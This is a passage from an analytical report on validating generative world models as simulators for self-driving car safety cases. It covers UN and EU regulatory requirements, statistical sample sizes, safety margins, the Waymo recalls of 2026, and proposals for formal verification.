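Both UN texts centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the texts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Developers can therefore argue for a new kind of simulator, but much depends on the assessor's judgement. Guidance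 on interpreting the rules is still a draft, which delegates may adopt in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

### Stating where a learned model is valid

For a conventional braking model, an engineer can state the envelope as a few ranges, such as speeds up to 60 miles an hour and friction coefficients between 0.3 and 0.9. A video world model takes whole images as input, and nobody knows which differences between images will make its predictions inaccurate. A developer can still describe the envelope by attributes of the driving situation. For example, five attributes (road type, weather, light, traffic density and how far the tested car strays from the recorded path) with five levels each give 3,125 combinations.

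To show with 95% confidence that the model gives the wrong outcome in fewer than 5% of trials, a tester needs 59 paired trials in a row in which the model and reality agree. Doing this for every combination would take about 184,000 real trials. Testing the 25 levels one at a time would take only 1,475, but would miss errors that arise from combinations, such as rain at night. A 5% error rate is also a very loose standard for a car that should crash no more than once in a million miles.

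Physical tests can't cover everything, so the EU regulation requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator "will perform in the same manner" outside them. The same equations of motion apply at 45 miles an hour as at 40 and 50, which is a reason to expect this of a physics model. A learned model may also interpolate well, but in MiraBench and WorldFailBench small changes to an action or an object's position caused world models to predict the wrong outcome. A developer would therefore need to argue separately that the model extrapolates, perhaps by keeping whole categories of situation out of the validation set and predicting the errors there before measuring them.

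The envelope also has to cover the software under test. A sensible scope statement would specify how much that software can change before the paired trials have to start again. The EU requirements for simulators don't include a rule for this.

### Data, validation and uncertainty

The manufacturer has to record which data it used to validate the simulator and how it fitted the simulator's parameters. If part of the simulator comes from another organisation, the manufacturer must explain why it trusts that part. This affects the Waymo World Model, which builds on a general video model from Google DeepMind. A developer using such a model could document its own driving recordings fairly easily, but would find it much harder to establish what a very large collection of general video contains. The developer would also need to check that none of the validation drives were in the training data,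 since a model can reproduce a drive it has memorised without being able to predict a new one.

For models that use randomness, the regulation requires the manufacturer to measure how much the results vary and to be able to rerun a simulation exactly. For a world model, this means storing the random seed, the model version and the tested software. Repeatability helps engineers investigate a simulated crash, but it doesn't show that the crash is realistic.

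The regulation suggests comparing simulations with physical tests on measures such as detection rates, positions, time to collision and the moment when braking starts. These are much better suited to assessing safety than scores for image quality. The manufacturer sets the threshold for agreement and has to justify it. This is a weak point, because the regulation refers to a tolerance for "sim-real correlation", and even a perfect correlation doesn't show that the predicted failure rates are right. An assessor could ask for the errors in the predicted failure rates, broken down by type of failure.

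The uncertainty requirements fit learned models least well. Under them, developers must give a distribution or confidence interval for critical parameters that can't be determined exactly, such as the friction coefficient in a braking model. A world model can have billions of parameters, hardly any of which means anything on its own, so a developer would have to measure the uncertainty in the model's outputs instead.

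The regulation also requires an estimate of the error caused by the modelling assumptions, which can be made, for example, by comparing modelling approaches. Comparing a learned traffic model with one based on classified human mistakes, such as Liu and colleagues' simulation of Mcity, would be more informative than comparing two networks trained on the same recordings.

Where the results are uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. If paired trials suggest that the simulator may understate the crash rate by up to a factor of three, and the limit is 10^-6 crashes per mile, the simulated rate must be below about 3.3 × 10^-7. But the right margin changes with the software. In the earlier example, where engineers fix mainly the failures their model can produce, the margin needed would rise from a factor of about 1.2 before the fixes to 2.8 after them.

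### DriveSafeSim and British policy

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves the methods of proving this to other rules and guidance. An earlier British document, the CertiCAV paper from the innovation agency Connected Places Catapult, stressed how a vehicle behaves as well as whether its components work. Liu and colleagues criticise it for offering no practical test methods.

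DriveSafeSim is a more direct attempt to establish whether generative world models can be trusted for this purpose. Autonomous Vehicle International describes it as a government-funded project in which Wayve and Warwick Manufacturing Group (WMG) at the University of Warwick are working to validate models such as GAIA-3. The project doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

The same partners also run DriveSafeAI, a £1.8 million project listed on the University of Warwick's *Test scenario* page. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the project covers scenario generation, the architecture of driving systems, model evaluation and simulator validation.

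The most useful thing DriveSafeSim could publish is a set of paired trials, each with its outcome in reality and in the model. Outsiders could then calculate how many real failures the model missed, and whether it missed more in particular weather or with particular software. Ideally, some of the tested policies would come from companies other than Wayve, to include different driving styles.

### Simulation alongside track tests and road miles

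Waymo has published its approach to deciding whether a release poses an unreasonable risk. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, Waymo divides hazards into three groups: those from the system's architecture, those from its driving behaviour and those that arise while the service is operating. A failed sensor would belong to the first group, and pulling out too early at a roundabout would belong to the second.

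*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes how Waymo tests one part of that driving behaviour, its response when another road user creates a sudden conflict. Engineers choose the conflicts using human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. They build simulations from sensor data that is simulated or recorded on a test track or public roads. Then they compare the collisions and serious injuries that occur when the software drives with those that occur under a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict.

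Much of the data comes from the track and the road, and the comparison between the software and a modelled human driver happens in simulation. Both drivers face the same simulated conflict, so an error in the tyre model affects both and may partly cancel out. But the modelled human doesn't look at camera images. If a generated motorcycle is easier to see than a real one, only the software benefits, and it looks better relative to the human than it should.

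Under the UN regulation, assessors would consider virtual, track and real-world tests together. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a paragraph that requires them to check whether the combined results cover enough to support the safety case. A gap in one kind of testing can be acceptable if another kind fills it. However, track and real-world tests can't fill many of the gaps in a world model's coverage, because developers use the model for situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage.

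Road data collected after release can show whether the simulator was right. The EU rules require a yearly report with evidence that the vehicle's safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before its release. Suppose a simulator predicts 40 injury crashes in 100 million miles and the fleet has 65. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 6, so the simulator's prediction was almost certainly too low. After 10 million miles, the prediction would be 4 and the real count perhaps 6 or 7, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers could find errors sooner by also predicting more frequent events, such as emergency braking.

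### The 2026 recalls

Waymo recalled its driving system twice in 2026 after failures on public roads. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep and slowed but kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away but injured no one, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

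The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area in which they drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's letters acknowledging the recalls, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), confirm the vehicle counts.

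| | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Events listed | 20 April | 11 April, 19 April and 18 May |
| Waymo decided on a recall | 24 April | 8 June |
| Date of Waymo's report in NHTSA's letter | 1 May | 12 June |
| NHTSA's letter | 11 May | 17 June |
| First response | Limits on driving where floods were likely | Limits on freeway driving |
| Final remedy | Still in development in the filing of 6 May | New software on all driverless vehicles by 29 June |

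These failures got past Waymo's testing, which included a great deal of simulation, and both filings leave the field for the cause blank. The simulator may have been wrong, showing the car getting through water that would carry a real one away. But it's also possible that Waymo never simulated a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, or that it did and counted slowing down as a pass. Or a test may have revealed the problem and Waymo may have judged the risk acceptable.

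Since the car had detected the water, more realistic images of floods might not have helped, but a test that counted entering deep water as a failure might have. Waymo could at least produce such scenes, as it had shown a generated flooded street in February, two months before the event. In the construction zones, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Lifelike sensor data matter for testing the first fault, but a simulator could reveal the second, a decision-making problem, without any images.

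The thirteen construction-zone events happened on only three days, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. The cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, every car that passes can mishandle it too. If the events on each day had a common cause, they are closer to three independent observations than to thirteen, and an estimate of the rate would have a relative standard error of about 58% instead of 28%. A simulator that varies each car's surroundings independently would not reproduce these clusters.

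The repair also shows why developers depend on simulation. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Even if all 3,871 cars had driven 200 miles on each of those nine days, they would have covered only about 7 million miles. That is far too few to measure a rare failure, so much of the evidence for the new version must have come from elsewhere.

### How much evidence to demand

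Developers have a reasonable argument for using generated tests before anyone has measured how accurate those tests are. Waymo presents its world model as a way to set a more rigorous safety benchmark, because the software has to handle rare events before the car encounters them on the road. If a company keeps all its existing tests and adds generated ones that can only block a release, even a crude simulator makes the standard stricter. A false failure wastes engineers' time, and fixing it could make the car drive worse on real roads. The argument no longer holds once a good simulated result replaces a real test or justifies a release the company would otherwise have delayed.

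Many researchers want learned models to be measured before their simulated results count as evidence of safety. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DrivingGen* that driving world models lack a rigorous benchmark and that generic video scores overlook image features that matter for safety. Yang, Chitta and colleagues, who built ReSim, say that models trained only on expert driving represent hazardous behaviour poorly, which limits their use for evaluating driving policies.

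Liu and colleagues want an independent organisation to run the tests, treat the driving system as a black box and publish an unbiased crash rate. They point out that companies have disclosed little about their test procedures. Independence would help with the choice of tests and thresholds, which the EU rules leave partly to the manufacturer. But an outside tester with a flawed simulator would still get the wrong crash rate.

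They also object to focusing on exotic events, citing a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile. For example, if they make up 1% of driving and 10% of crashes, a mile in them is about 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary mile.

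A more ambitious proposal would replace sampling with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a system with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof can be probabilistic, and the world model can include uncertainty about how the world works. One way to do this is to use a whole set of models, ℳ, and prove that

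P_M(F) ≤ ε for every M in ℳ

If the real environment distribution p is in ℳ, the real failure probability is at most ε. Unlike a simulation, the proof can't miss a failure through bad luck in sampling. Most current world models are trained black-box simulators, which rank near the bottom of the paper's scale of world models because people can't inspect their assumptions.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model of the physical world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols rather than physical things, and that many real systems are too complex to model or measure in the necessary detail. Supporters accept that a safety guarantee is only as good as the model behind it, but they see an advantage in having the model's assumptions written down so that others can dispute them.

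At the roundabout, the assumptions might be that an approaching driver travels at no more than 20 miles an hour, reacts within 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² or harder. Such a driver can always stop within about 27 metres, so a car that pulls out only when the gap is larger is provably safe under those assumptions. A driver looking at a phone might take 2.5 seconds to react and need about 36 metres. Engineers can widen the assumptions to include that driver, but the car will then wait for longer gaps. If they include drivers who never react, the car may wait at the entrance until the road is empty. To choose a limit between these extremes, they would need recordings of real traffic that show how often drivers take longer than 2.5 seconds to react.
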